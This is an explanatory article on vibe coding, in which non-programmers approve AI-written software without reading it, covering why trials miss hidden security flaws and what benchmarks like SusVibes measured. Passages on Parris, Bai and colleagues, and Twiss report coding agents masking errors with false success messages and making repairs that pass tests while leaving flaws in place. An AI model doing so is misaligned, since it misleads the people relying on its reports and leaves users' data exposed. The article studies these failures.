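# Vibe coding and non-expert overseers of AI-written software

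## What vibe coding is and who does it

Vibe coding is a way of building software in which a person tells an AI system what to make, tries the result and asks for changes, without reading the code. The AI system is usually a coding agent, a program built around a large language model (LLM) that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input. The person who decides whether the result goes into use is the overseer of the agent's work. In vibe coding, the overseer decides without having read the code, often because they could not understand it. People who have never programmed now build online shops, customer databases and staff systems this way, and other people trust those systems with their data. The practice is also relevant to an older concern in AI safety about how humans can supervise an AI system on work they cannot judge for themselves.

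### Where the term came from

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI and once led AI work at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on February 2, 2025. He described a kind of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He spoke his requests aloud to an AI model inside Cursor, a code editor, and accepted every change without reading it. He pasted error messages back to the model without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could easily follow. He said the method was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

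Within six weeks, the programmer Simon Willison objected that people were using the term for any code written with an LLM's help. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, Willison (2025) defined it as building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes. If a developer has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and could explain it to somebody else, Willison counts that as ordinary software development, even if an LLM wrote the code. The glossary entry *Vibe coding* from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, similarly excludes code that has had any human review.

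In *Vibe Coding*, the software writer Martin Fowler (2026) distinguishes vibe coding from "agentic programming", which many professionals now do. In agentic programming, an LLM writes all the code, but the programmer still reviews it and cares about its structure. Fowler concedes that many people use "vibe coding" for both.

Research on vibe coding also uses the term loosely. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), a report on a large survey of programmers, defines it as generating entire applications from prompts, without specifying whether anyone reads the code afterwards. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, included whatever programmers themselves called vibe coding. They collected 35 videos from YouTube and Twitch and analysed five in detail, totalling about eight and a half hours of programmers thinking aloud as they worked. These programmers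 scanned the generated code quickly, tried out the application, and sometimes edited the code by hand. Much of this is not vibe coding by Willison's definition. Everyone in the videos had programming skill, so the study doesn't show how beginners work.

Vibe coding, in the narrow sense, is building software by instructing an AI agent and accepting its code without reading it. This sense is the useful one for questions about oversight because it covers cases where no human judges the code.

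### Borderline cases

Writing software with AI counts as vibe coding if no human reads the code before accepting it, regardless of the person's skill, the tool they use or the quality of the result.

An expert who doesn't read the code the AI writes is vibe coding. Karpathy did this himself, and Willison has published more than 80 experiments he made this way.

A novice who asks a second AI system to check the code is still vibe coding, because no human has reviewed it. The check could catch faults that a tired professional would miss. But the novice has to decide what to do about the reported faults, and cannot tell which are real without asking another AI system. If the novice pays a developer to review the code before launch, it stops being vibe-coded once the developer has read it.

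A novice who scrolls through the code but understands none of it also seems to fit OpenSSF's definition of vibe coding, which refers to accepting code "without reviewing it or understanding it". Looking at code one cannot follow probably doesn't count as reviewing it.

The term is hard to apply when a programmer reads the code that handles logins and payments but accepts the rest unread. Taken literally, OpenSSF's rule would mean that none of the project counts as vibe-coded, because part of it was reviewed. It makes more sense to apply the term only to the code nobody read. A project can then be partly vibe-coded, as a lot of professional work probably is.

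### Three kinds of overseer

People who approve unread code differ in what they would get out of reading it.

Some vibe coders, such as Karpathy, can judge the code but do not read it. They lack the time or inclination, or they have come to trust the agent.

Others can read code but know little about security. They can follow what a file does and see whether it matches the request, but may still miss the line that lets a stranger download the customer list. Spotting it takes knowledge of how attackers work, which many programming jobs don't require.

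And some cannot read code at all. They have the running program to go by, and whatever the agent tells them about it.

A non-expert overseer is someone who could not judge the code even by reading it carefully. People who cannot read code are non-experts on every question about it. A programmer without security knowledge is a non-expert only on security questions, so the same person can be an expert overseer of a page layout and a non-expert overseer of a login system. An expert who doesn't read the code still counts as an expert. A later deadline or a company rule might get an expert to read the code, but reading it would not help someone who cannot understand it.

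### One session, from prompt to public website

Suppose the owner of a small physiotherapy practice, who has never programmed, wants patients to book online. She opens Lovable, a Swedish service that builds applications from a chat, and types that patients should be able to create an account, pick a free slot and see their past appointments.

The coding agent writes a few dozen files. Some of the code will run in the patient's browser and draw the calendar, and some will run on a server, a computer that answers the browser's requests. The agent also sets up a database to store the patients' names and appointments. It runs the program, reads the error messages, corrects its mistakes, and after some minutes shows her a working preview.

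The calendar week starts on Sunday, and the owner of the practice asks the agent to start it on Monday. The agent changes the code, and a diff records the change by listing the lines removed and added in each file. Professional reviewers mostly work from diffs because reading twenty changed lines is easier than rereading the whole program. Karpathy stopped reading diffs when he pressed "Accept All". The owner never opens the diff. She looks at the preview and sees that the week now starts on Monday.

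Next she tries the site by creating an account, booking a slot and finding the booking on her page. This is a functional test, a check that the program does what she asked. Agents often write automated functional tests too, small programs that run the application and compare the outcome with the expected one. A security test checks that the program resists a particular misuse. Here, she could log in as one patient and request another patient's appointments, but she doesn't think to. She also never asked the agent to keep patients out of each other's records, because that seemed obvious to her. This is an unstated requirement, something the software must do to be safe or correct that the user did not ask for. If the agent left it out, the site has a hidden defect, a fault that does not show in ordinary use.

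The same goes for secrets such as API keys, which work like passwords that programs use to identify themselves to each other. The site needs one if it sends text-message reminders through a paid service. Willison warns beginners about these keys because keeping them from leaking requires some understanding of how the code works. If a key ends up in the code sent to the browser, any visitor who knows where to look can read it.

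The last step is deployment, putting the program on a server where anyone with the address can reach it. This used to require separate skills, so a lot of amateur software stayed on its author's computer. According to the investment-research firm Sacra, Lovable has included hosting, a database, file storage and login in its product since September 2025, so users have less to set up separately. The owner gives her approval by pressing a button to publish the site, and from then on patients are typing their details into it.

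Lovable has added automatic security scans, so a warning could have appeared first. The physiotherapist has no engineering team, but in a larger company, as Sacra notes, a product manager may build the first version and hand the code to engineers, some of whom will presumably read it.

### Security terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent. One kind is broken access control, in which the program does not check whether a user may see or change something, such as whether a patient logged in to the booking site may see a given record.

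Severity ratings for vulnerabilities usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can exploit it over the internet, needs no account or help from a victim, and can read, alter or destroy more once inside. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The base score doesn't account for how sensitive a particular site's data is. Scanning tools and research teams also assign labels such as "critical" by their own rules, so the word may mean different things in different studies.

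A CVE record is an entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each entry has an identifier, made of a year and a number, so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. The catalogue mainly covers products that many people or organisations use, so a booking site for one practice will almost never get a record, even if it leaks every appointment. Counts of CVE records are therefore a poor guide to how many vibe-coded sites are vulnerable.

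The OWASP categories come from a list of the ten main security risks in web applications, which the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project revises every few years. Broken access control ranked first in both the 2021 and the 2025 editions. Other entries include injection, in which the program runs text typed by a visitor as a command, and security misconfiguration, such as settings that leave a database open. Researchers who want finer divisions use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of hundreds of types of flaw.

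### How many people do it

Nobody has counted vibe coders. The most detailed figures come from Lovable, and they show fast growth. *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round* (Çıtak, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the company's chief executive, Anton Osika, gave figures of nearly eight million users and 100,000 new products a day. A year later, *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (Verna, 2026), by the company's head of growth, gave figures of 1.2 million new projects a week, or about 170,000 a day, and more than a billion monthly visits to Lovable-built applications. Lovable's August 2026 funding announcement had reported more than 60 million projects since the November 2024 launch and over 900 million monthly visits, but no number of users.

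The number of projects is a poor measure of use, though, because one person can start a dozen in an afternoon and abandon them all. The August figures work out to about 15 visits per project per month, and since a few popular applications must take a large share of the traffic, the typical project probably has hardly any visitors apart from its maker. The number of vibe-coded applications that hold strangers' data is likely to be far below 60 million, but even 1% of that total would be 600,000 applications.

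The main source on who vibe codes is Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), which combines usage data with a survey from May 2026. It reports that 80% of builders describe their role as non-technical and that nearly two-thirds work outside the technology industry, in fields such as education, retail, finance and healthcare. The survey had more than 14,300 respondents, according to Business Insider's *5 Surprising Things We Just Learned About the People Who Use Lovable* (2026). Nobody outside the company has audited these figures, and a survey of active users tends to over-represent enthusiasts, as The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* cautions. Some people in non-technical roles can also read code, such as founders and designers who learned to program years ago, so the 80% is only a rough guide to the share of non-expert overseers.

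Business Insider reported that around 80% of users also build alone, down from 88.8% earlier in 2026. If both shares describe the same population, at least 60% of users are non-technical and build alone, with no colleague on the project to catch what they miss.

Many of them are planning more than throwaway weekend projects. Of those surveyed, 54.6% said they were building a business and another 24.6% had side projects they hoped to earn money from, although 60.5% had earned nothing so far. Lovable lists customer-management tools, inventory systems, HR platforms and online shops among the things people make. Fowler advises keeping vibe coding for disposable software used only by its author or by a close group who understand and accept the risks, a description that an HR platform is unlikely to fit.

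Replit, a competing platform, has a larger user count, but the count is a less useful measure of vibe coding because an unknown share of those users came to learn programming. Data Phoenix's *Replit launches Agent 4* gives the platform over 50 million users in 2026. Replit began as a place to write code in the browser, popular in schools and coding clubs, and Sacra's *AI Agents Drive Replit's Builder Shift* puts it at 20 million users by 2023, before it had an agent.

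Vibe coding was still a minority habit among professional developers in 2025. In Stack Overflow's annual survey that year, nearly 72% of respondents said it was not part of their professional work and another 5% rejected it emphatically, leaving less than a quarter who gave any other answer. AI agents have since spread through workplaces. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to a smaller survey in April 2026 used agents at work every day, up from 14% the year before. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* warns against treating respondents to the annual survey as a random sample of developers, because people choose whether to answer and frequent users of the site are more likely to see it. The rise in agent use is large enough that the 2025 figure for vibe coding is probably out of date, but it is hard to say by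 how much, because the agent figures don't show whether daily users review the code changes.

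## What running a program shows and what it hides

Someone who doesn't read the code can still use the program and see whether it does what they wanted, which seems to be the main check that vibe coders make. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Shah and colleagues (2025) watched 19 students from two computer science courses build a web application in Replit, which hides the code by default. The students mostly tried out the prototype or asked for repairs. They rarely opened the code, including the ten from an advanced software engineering course.

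*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) found similar habits in 101 blog posts, articles and forum threads. Of 132 accounts of how people checked AI-written code, 36% described skipping any check beyond running it, another 18% described trusting it, and 29% described manual testing or editing. These are percentages of anecdotes, not people, so they can't show how common each habit is.

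Trying a program reveals many faults. If the calendar page crashes, the owner of the physiotherapy practice needs no training to see that something is wrong. Testers use the word "oracle" for whatever lets them tell correct behaviour from incorrect. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call an oracle implicit if it works without any knowledge of what the program is for, as a crash does. The owner also knows things that a hired programmer would not, such as that she closes on Wednesdays and that a first visit takes 45 minutes and later ones take 30. If the site got either of these wrong, she would probably notice within minutes. She can judge what appears on her screen well, as long as she knows what should appear there.

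### The missing check

Suppose the booking site gives each appointment a number, and a patient who clicks on a booking goes to an address ending in /appointments/4127. When the owner clicks on her test booking, the right appointment appears. The code behind the page might look like this, in the programming language Python:

```python
@app.get("/appointments/<int:number>")
def show_appointment(number):
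    patient = require_login()
    appointment = find_appointment(number)
    return show_page(appointment)
```

The first two lines make the function handle addresses of this form. The third identifies the logged-in patient and blocks anyone who hasn't logged in. The last two fetch the appointment with the number in the address and send it to the browser. No line checks whether the patient asking to see the appointment is the one who made it. If a patient changes 4127 to 4126 in the address bar, the site shows a stranger's name, appointment time and reason for visiting. Requiring a login doesn't prevent this, since anyone can create an account.

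Two more lines, placed before the last one, would close the hole:

```python
    if appointment.patient_id != patient.id:
        return "Not found", 404
```

When the owner looks at her own test booking, both versions of the site behave the same way. They differ only when someone requests a record that isn't theirs, which she has no reason to do.

This well-known kind of broken access control is called an insecure direct object reference. Y-Security's *Insecure Direct Object Reference Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives the example of a user who changes the 123 at the end of a profile address to 124. Human programmers were making this mistake long before coding agents existed. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American and Australian partners, lists a 2019 breach in which such a flaw exposed more than 800 million personal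 financial files at a US company.

CISA recommends checking permission on every request that reads, changes or deletes sensitive data. It also warns that no simple library or security function can supply the check, because each use is different. On the booking site, for example, the two extra lines would lock the owner out of her patients' appointments, so the site needs an exception for staff, and perhaps another for a parent who books for a child. The owner has never spelled out who may see what, so the agent has to guess.

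### What a successful trial is worth

How much safer should the owner feel after the site has worked for her? Call the event that the site has the flaw F, and the event that it works in her trial W. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a site which works has the flaw:

P(F | W) = P(W | F) × P(F) / P(W)

The missing check changes nothing she sees, so a site with the flaw is as likely to pass her trial as any other site, and P(W | F) equals P(W). The two terms cancel in Bayes' theorem, leaving P(F | W) = P(F), which means the flaw is as likely after the successful trial as it was before.

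Suppose 30 of 100 booking sites have the flaw, and 80% of sites pass their owners' trials whether or not they have it. Then 24 flawed sites and 56 sound ones pass. The owners have rejected 20 sites with visible problems, but 30% of the 80 that go into use still have the hidden flaw.

The 30% figure is invented, but the argument works for any other figure. CPO Magazine's *OWASP Top 10 2025* reports that broken access control was found in 3.73% of the applications tested for OWASP's list. The rate for vibe-coded sites could be much higher or lower. Finding out requires running security tests on programs that already work, as the SusVibes benchmark does.

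The argument's weak point is its assumption that hidden and visible faults are unrelated. A careless agent might produce more of both. If only 70% of the flawed sites passed, against 90% of the sound ones, 21 flawed and 63 sound sites would be in use, and the share of flawed sites would fall from 30% to 25%. So a smooth trial can be weak evidence of general competence. But flawed sites might also pass more often than sound ones. A permission check can itself cause a visible fault, such as shutting a patient out of her own booking, and a site without the check can't fail that way. If every flawed site passed and 80% of the sound ones did, the share would rise to about 35%. Which effect is larger probably depends on the agent and the flaw. Either way, passing the trial is far from enough to show that a site is sound.

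### Rare faults and deliberate searches

Some faults do show in ordinary use, but seldom. Suppose the connection to the database drops during one booking in 1,000, and the site loses that booking without a warning. The chance that a single trial goes well is 0.999, so the chance that the owner sees the fault at least once in 50 independent trials is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. If she began by thinking there was a 30% chance that the site had such a fault, 50 clean trials should bring her down to 29%. She would need about 3,000 trial bookings for a 95% chance of seeing it. Her patients, at 40 bookings a day, would make that many in 75 days, so they will probably find the fault for her.

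This calculation assumes that her trials resemble real use, and often they don't. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) lists race conditions and resource leaks among the flaws people may approve when they judge code by its results. A race condition is a fault that depends on the timing of two events, as when two patients press "Book" on the last free slot at the same instant and both get it. One person testing alone has almost no chance of causing that, however many bookings she makes. A resource leak, in which the program fails to release memory or connections it has finished using, may take weeks to slow the site down.

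These odds are even less reassuring for security flaws, because attackers look for them deliberately. In ordinary use, the chance that a patient edits the number in the address may be one in many thousands, but an attacker who knows about this type of flaw will try that first. CISA notes that attackers can find and exploit such flaws at scale with automated tools. A script that makes ten requests a second could copy 5,000 appointments in a little over eight minutes. CISA recommends replacing the numbers with long random identifiers, which are much harder to guess, but adds that they should not serve as the security check.

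If a program has worked for a month, that is decent evidence that it lacks the faults users run into by accident, but hardly any evidence that it lacks the faults somebody has to look for.

### How repair filters the faults

Vibe coding normally goes through many rounds of trial and repair. Each round removes faults that the user can see, but no part of the process is aimed at the faults that the user can't see.

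Suppose a new site has 40 faults, 32 visible and eight hidden, and each round of repair fixes half of the remaining visible ones.

| Rounds of repair | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Hidden share of all faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 89% |

The site's faults have fallen from 40 to nine, a drop of 78%. The faults the owner can see have fallen by 97%, so the site seems to her to have improved more than it has. Nearly all the remaining faults are of a kind she has no way of noticing, so by the end she can tell little about the site's safety from how polished it looks.

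The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it counts every repair as a real one. An agent can also make an error message go away by hiding the error. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) describes a function that tries to save data and, if the save fails, writes a line to a log and reports success anyway. On the booking site, the patient would see "Booking confirmed" and the practice would have no booking. An owner who had complained about an error on that page would think it had been fixed. If one repair in eight worked like this, the 31 repairs in the table would add about four hidden faults, leaving the site with 12 instead of eight.

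Parris suggests that training encourages this habit because the people who rate a model's output can see a crash and mark it down, but may miss a program that carries on with a wrong result. The model therefore learns to avoid visible failures. As indirect evidence, Parris ran a scanner over 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by humans. It found 0.435 serious cases of concealed or mishandled failure per AI file and 0.242 per human file, a ratio of 1.8. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, because Parris built the scanner to look for patterns the hypothesis predicts, some of which programmers use on purpose, and counting patterns in finished files can't show what caused them.

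More direct evidence shows that repairs can pass their tests and still leave the problem in place. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven agent systems on security-related coding tasks. In one task, the program built an operating system command from external text, so an attacker could insert their own commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous step. The code passed its functional tests because they used only harmless text.

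Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 such silent failures in 1,030 runs, or about 17%. They examined by hand only the code that automatic tools had flagged, so they didn't count any flaws the tools missed. The rate may well be out of date, because all seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is far weaker than the agents people use now. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the model, since a test that uses only harmless text will pass any code that handles harmless text.

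### The oracle problem

The owner never sees the faulty behaviour in the cases described so far. If she saw a stranger's appointment on a patient's screen, she would know at once that it was wrong. With other faults, she sees the faulty output every day but cannot tell that it is wrong. Software testers call this the oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing what the correct output is.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To tell whether that is right, the tester needs to know that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. Anyone can look up that rule, but for most real programs the right answers are not known in advance and take a lot of effort to work out by hand.

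Office workers had this problem with spreadsheets long before vibe coding. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* observes that there is usually nothing to check a complex spreadsheet's results against except its own calculations, which may be wrong. The owner of the practice is in the same position when the site reports that she earned £11,240 in March, because she asked for the report to avoid adding up the figures herself.

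Mughal and Bilal describe three partial ways around this that would work on the booking site. An assertion states a condition that the output must always meet, such as that every appointment on a patient's page belongs to that patient. A metamorphic relation compares two related runs instead of checking one against a known answer. For example, two unrelated patients who open the same address should never both see the appointment, and a tester can check this without knowing what the appointment is. Differential testing compares two programs that should agree. The owner could do a simple version by keeping her paper diary for one month and comparing its totals with the site's.

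Each of these methods requires somebody to think of the condition, relation or comparison. The owner can leave that to the agent, which can write dozens of automated tests, but their value depends on where the expected results come from. If the agent derives them from the code it has just written, the tests will pass whatever the code does now. Mughal and Bilal note that such tests can catch later changes but not a bug that is already there. For the booking site, the agent might write a test in which a patient logs in, requests appointment 4127 and receives appointment 4127. The flawed code would pass, and the owner would see only successful tests.

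Tests derived from a written requirement are better. If the owner had typed "patients must never see each other's appointments", the agent could have tested the code against that. A capable agent may also apply this requirement without being told, because it has learned from its training data that medical appointments are private. But the owner is then relying on the model's general knowledge, with no document that anyone could check. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of AI-written or AI-judged tests and found that just over half also reached their verdicts without any specification.

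### Kinds of hidden defect and what reveals them

Hidden defects differ in what it would take to find them, and some are within the owner's reach.

The booking example is a case of missing protection, where the program does everything the owner asked but also permits something it shouldn't. In the sample that Bai and colleagues collected, this was the most common silent failure, at 48% of confirmed cases. It can be found only by trying to misuse the program or by reading the code. The owner could try one misuse in five minutes by copying the web address of an appointment, logging in as a different patient in another browser and pasting it in. That would test only one page. Identifiers also travel in form fields, in cookies and in data that the browser exchanges with the server in the background. CISA describes attacks through each of these, so a full test takes someone who knows where to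 look.

Scanning software detects some missing protections better than others. A different paper also titled *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), on technical debt, reports that early products that looked finished repeatedly failed basic security scans. The scans found passwords or keys written into the code, missing login checks and unsafe handling of input. Scanners are less reliable at finding the flaw in the booking site. According to CISA, some can't detect it at all and others need special configuration, because the software can't determine which patient should see which record.

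A wrong result that looks plausible is a failure of the oracle. If the March total includes cancelled appointments, it might be £11,240 instead of £10,600, and either figure would look normal. The owner would catch a gross error, such as a total of £11 million, unaided. She could catch the subtler error with a small independent calculation. She could set up a test month with three appointments, cancel one, and check whether the program's total matches the one she works out in her head. She can do this without reading code, but only if she suspects that cancellations might be a problem.

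Invented data is harder to spot, because there may be no calculation to repeat. The program displays something that has no source, such as sample patients left over from development or a default figure that appears when the real one fails to load. False reports of success, like the one in the listing by Parris, are also invented data. hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jamie Twiss, who asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that referred to a column missing from its data. No change to the code could supply the column. The older versions tended to point out the problem or add a check for it. Twiss complained that coding assistants had moved towards output that runs cleanly but is subtly wrong. The test was small and the models are now out of date, but the failure is easy to understand, since a program that fills the gap with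 other numbers will run.

Tracing data back to its source can reveal that it is invented. The owner can add a booking with an odd name and see whether the figures change. She can check her phone to see whether a reminder the site marked as "sent" has arrived. If she can disconnect the database, she can see whether the dashboard still shows healthy numbers, which would mean they are invented.

The last kind is code that nobody can maintain, even though the program may work perfectly today. *Vibe Coding in Practice*, the paper on technical debt, warns that each time an agent regenerates code, it risks duplicating logic and blurring the boundaries between parts of the program. Suppose the rule that patients may cancel up to 24 hours ahead ends up in three places in the code. When the owner asks for 48 hours, the agent changes only two of them, so patients who cancel by text message still get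 the old rule. Testing the earlier version could not have exposed this problem, because all three copies of the rule matched.

A programmer who read the code would notice the duplication, and some tools measure it automatically. The owner's warning sign is that a change in one place breaks something in another, and rerunning old tests after every change would show her that sooner. Some people notice the problem only when the project stalls. Of 132 accounts of vibe coding that Fawzy and colleagues collected, 11% described code that broke down or became too tangled to fix, and some of those builders gave up. Better agents may be able to untangle code that the agents of 2025 could not, in which case this kind of defect will matter less. They are less likely to fix the missing check on the booking site, because nobody will ask an agent to repair a page that appears to work.

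## How often working code fails hidden checks in controlled tests

To find out how often working code hides a security flaw, researchers give a coding agent a task, check that the result works, and then run security tests the agent has never seen. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with SusVibes, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules) they designed for vibe coding. Its 186 tasks involve adding features to real software projects, and each has separate functional and security tests.

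### Building a task from an old mistake

Every SusVibes task starts from a security flaw that human programmers wrote and later repaired. Zhao and colleagues searched about 20,000 security repairs recorded in the public change histories of open-source projects. They looked for repairs to Python projects that also changed the project's automated tests. They used the tests added with each repair as the security tests and the project's existing tests as the functional tests.

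They then took the version from just before the repair, in which the feature worked but had the flaw. One AI agent deleted the feature from it. Another wrote a request for the feature that described what it should do without mentioning security. A third compared the request with the repaired code, line by line, to make sure the request gave a reason for everything the repaired code did.

To confirm that the tests worked, Zhao and colleagues ran them on three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail, the flawed original had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both. Five software engineers also read the security tests, because a test written for one repair may fail another repair that is equally safe. The remaining tasks come from 100 projects and cover 79 types of flaw.

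Each task has an average of 67 functional tests and three or four security tests. The functional tests are far more thorough than what the owner of the physiotherapy practice would do by clicking around her booking site. The tasks are also harder in some ways than building a small site from scratch, because the new feature must fit into an existing project averaging 236,000 lines of code.

### What the agents of 2025 scored

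Zhao and colleagues tested 12 setups, combining three agent programs with four models. The best at producing working code was SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. It passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks, or 106 of 186. It passed both kinds of test on 11.8%, or 22 tasks. The share of its working solutions that were insecure is therefore

1 − 11.8 / 57.0 ≈ 0.793

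or 79.3%. Someone who accepted every solution that passed the functional tests would have taken on 84 flawed features and 22 sound ones.

No setup did much better on security. The highest score for passing both kinds of test was 12.9%, from Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent, and the lowest was 3.8%. Gemini 3 Pro produced working code for 37.1% of the tasks, far fewer than Claude, but about a third of that code was secure, compared with about a fifth of Claude's. An overseer who chose between the two by how often their code worked would have picked Claude, whose working code was less often secure.

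One of the failures was in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites in Python. The agent had to write the function that checks a password at login. These checks are slow on purpose, to hinder attackers who try millions of guesses. But if a site ran the slow check only for usernames that exist, an attacker could time its refusals and learn who has an account. Django avoids this by running an equally slow dummy check for unknown usernames. It also needs a dummy check for accounts that exist but have no usable password, for example because the person logs in through another service. The agent's function refused those logins immediately, which reveals that the accounts exist.

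The code correctly refused the login, so it passed the functional tests. On the booking site, the same flaw could let a stranger work out that a particular person is a patient.

Another task, from the aiohttp-session project, required code to keep track of logged-in visitors. The agent's version read when each session began and how long it should last, but never checked whether the session had expired. A thief who copied someone's login cookie could keep using it months after it should have stopped working. This seems considerably worse than the Django flaw, but SusVibes counts each as one failure. So 79.3% is the share of working solutions with a known type of flaw, and some of those flaws would do little harm on a small site.

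All 12 setups included a general instruction to follow good security practice, so the agents' failures weren't just due to security going unmentioned. When Zhao and colleagues also named the type of flaw to avoid, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet often still introduced it. The agent improved only from 11.8% to 15.1%, or six more tasks, and produced slightly less working code.

Features that spread across several files were harder. In the same setup, 15.4% of solutions were working and secure when the reference solution changed one file, compared with 4.3% when it changed two and 3.0% when it changed more. The last two figures represent one success each, out of 23 and 33 tasks, so the drop is real but its size is uncertain.

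### Why the score is no comparison with human programmers

SusVibes includes only tasks where a human programmer first wrote insecure code, so its 79.3% figure can't show that AI agents write less secure code than people do. On every task, the original programmers' code passes all the functional tests and fails the security tests, so their score for code that both works and is secure is 0%.

Suppose programmers write 10,000 features, and 200 of them have a security flaw that someone later repairs. Their error rate is 2%, but on a benchmark made from those 200 features it would be 100%. An agent that gets 160 of the 200 wrong has an 80% error rate on the benchmark, but its overall rate also depends on the other 9,800 features. If it makes no mistakes in those, its overall rate is 1.6%, slightly better than the programmers'. If it gets 5% of them wrong, its overall rate is 6.5%, more than three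 times theirs.

For the same reason, Zhao and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that users who accept code after it passes functional tests will be left with vulnerabilities around 80% of the time. That figure applies to features where a competent programmer has already made a security mistake. Logins, payments and patient records are often among them, but changing the first day of the week in a calendar is not.

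Other limits could move the figure in either direction. The security tests check for one known flaw per task, so a solution that passes may still have a different one. The tasks are all in Python and come from established open-source projects, whereas a typical vibe coder starts a new project. The requests also include technical details that the tests depend on and that a beginner would leave out.

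SusVibes establishes a narrower point, that code can pass a large set of functional tests and still be insecure, even when professionals wrote the tests and the agent had instructions to be careful.

### Two further tests

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to put agents in the position of the human who made the original mistake. They traced each flaw back to the change that introduced it and asked the agent to make that change. SusVibes instead starts from the version just before the repair, which may be years after the flaw entered the code. SecureVibeBench has 105 tasks from 41 projects in C and C++. Programmers in these languages have to manage the computer's memory directly, and small mistakes can let an attacker take over a program.

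Each task comes with a small program that triggers the original flaw if present. Chen and colleagues also ran a scanner over the agents' code to look for new flaws. SWE-agent again had the best result, this time with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its code was correct on 46.7% of the tasks, and correct with no sign of a flaw on 23.8%, so nearly half of its correct solutions failed a security check.

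Some of those may have been fine, because the scanner was often wrong. Chen and colleagues examined 120 of its warnings by hand and found that 11.4% pointed to real vulnerabilities, 39.0% to code that could be dangerous under certain conditions, and 49.6% to no problem. The scanner also raised about half as many warnings when they compared the agents' code with the human's version instead of with the code before the change, which suggests that the human programmers' code triggered many of the same warnings.

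The failure rate is lower in SecureVibeBench than in SusVibes, but it's hard to say whether that's because of the newer model, the different languages or the way the tasks were chosen. Memory errors also matter less to vibe coders, whose sites mostly run on languages that manage memory automatically. SecureVibeBench is more useful for checking that the gap between working code and secure code isn't specific to one benchmark.

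Neither benchmark uses the kind of request a non-expert makes. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) set out to study office workers who ask a chatbot for a small script. Kahn and Hastings asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write three scripts each: one to collect product prices from a website, one to email a list of people, and one to sort new files into folders. They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, review the nine scripts, and it reported vulnerabilities in all of them.

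This result is much weaker than it sounds. Claude Code was told to list at most five problems per script, and it listed exactly five for each, 45 in total. It might have done the same for a carefully written script, but Kahn and Hastings had none for comparison. They also didn't try to exploit the flaws. After merging duplicates, they had 17 types of problem. Some are real dangers, such as a script that will fetch any address it is given, even one inside a company's private network, but the list also includes dead code, which never runs.

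Kahn and Hastings conclude that the choice of chatbot hardly matters, because each one's scripts had between 12 and 14 of the 17 types. But the quota of five per script would make the counts similar whatever the scripts were like. The requests also name particular Python libraries and ask for a "CSS selector", a way of pointing to part of a web page that few office workers have heard of, so they aren't in a layperson's words. Controlled research has yet to show much about how secure code is when real beginners ask for it in their own words.

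### Working code that maintainers would turn down

Automated tests also miss defects other than security flaws. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 tasks from large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the human-written tests on about 38% of the tasks, but reviewers who knew the projects' code found none of the agent's work ready to use as it stood. Even solutions that did the main job correctly had problems such as inadequate tests, missing documentation or poor code quality.

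METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark in which agents try to fix reported problems in open-source projects and automated tests grade the results. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written solutions from several generations of models. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the tests. They also rejected some human-written changes that their projects had accepted, but METR's estimate allows for this inconsistency.

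The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would get comments and try again. The agents would probably have got more of their work accepted with the same chance. A vibe coder can ask for as many revisions as she likes, but she can't supply the comments a maintainer would have made.

Not every rejection would matter to the owner of the booking site. A maintainer may reject code because it ignores the project's conventions, but she has none. She would care a great deal about solutions that were rejected because they broke something elsewhere in the program or didn't properly fix the problem. Poor structure falls in between, because it does her no harm until she asks for a change.

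### Is security improving as fast as function?

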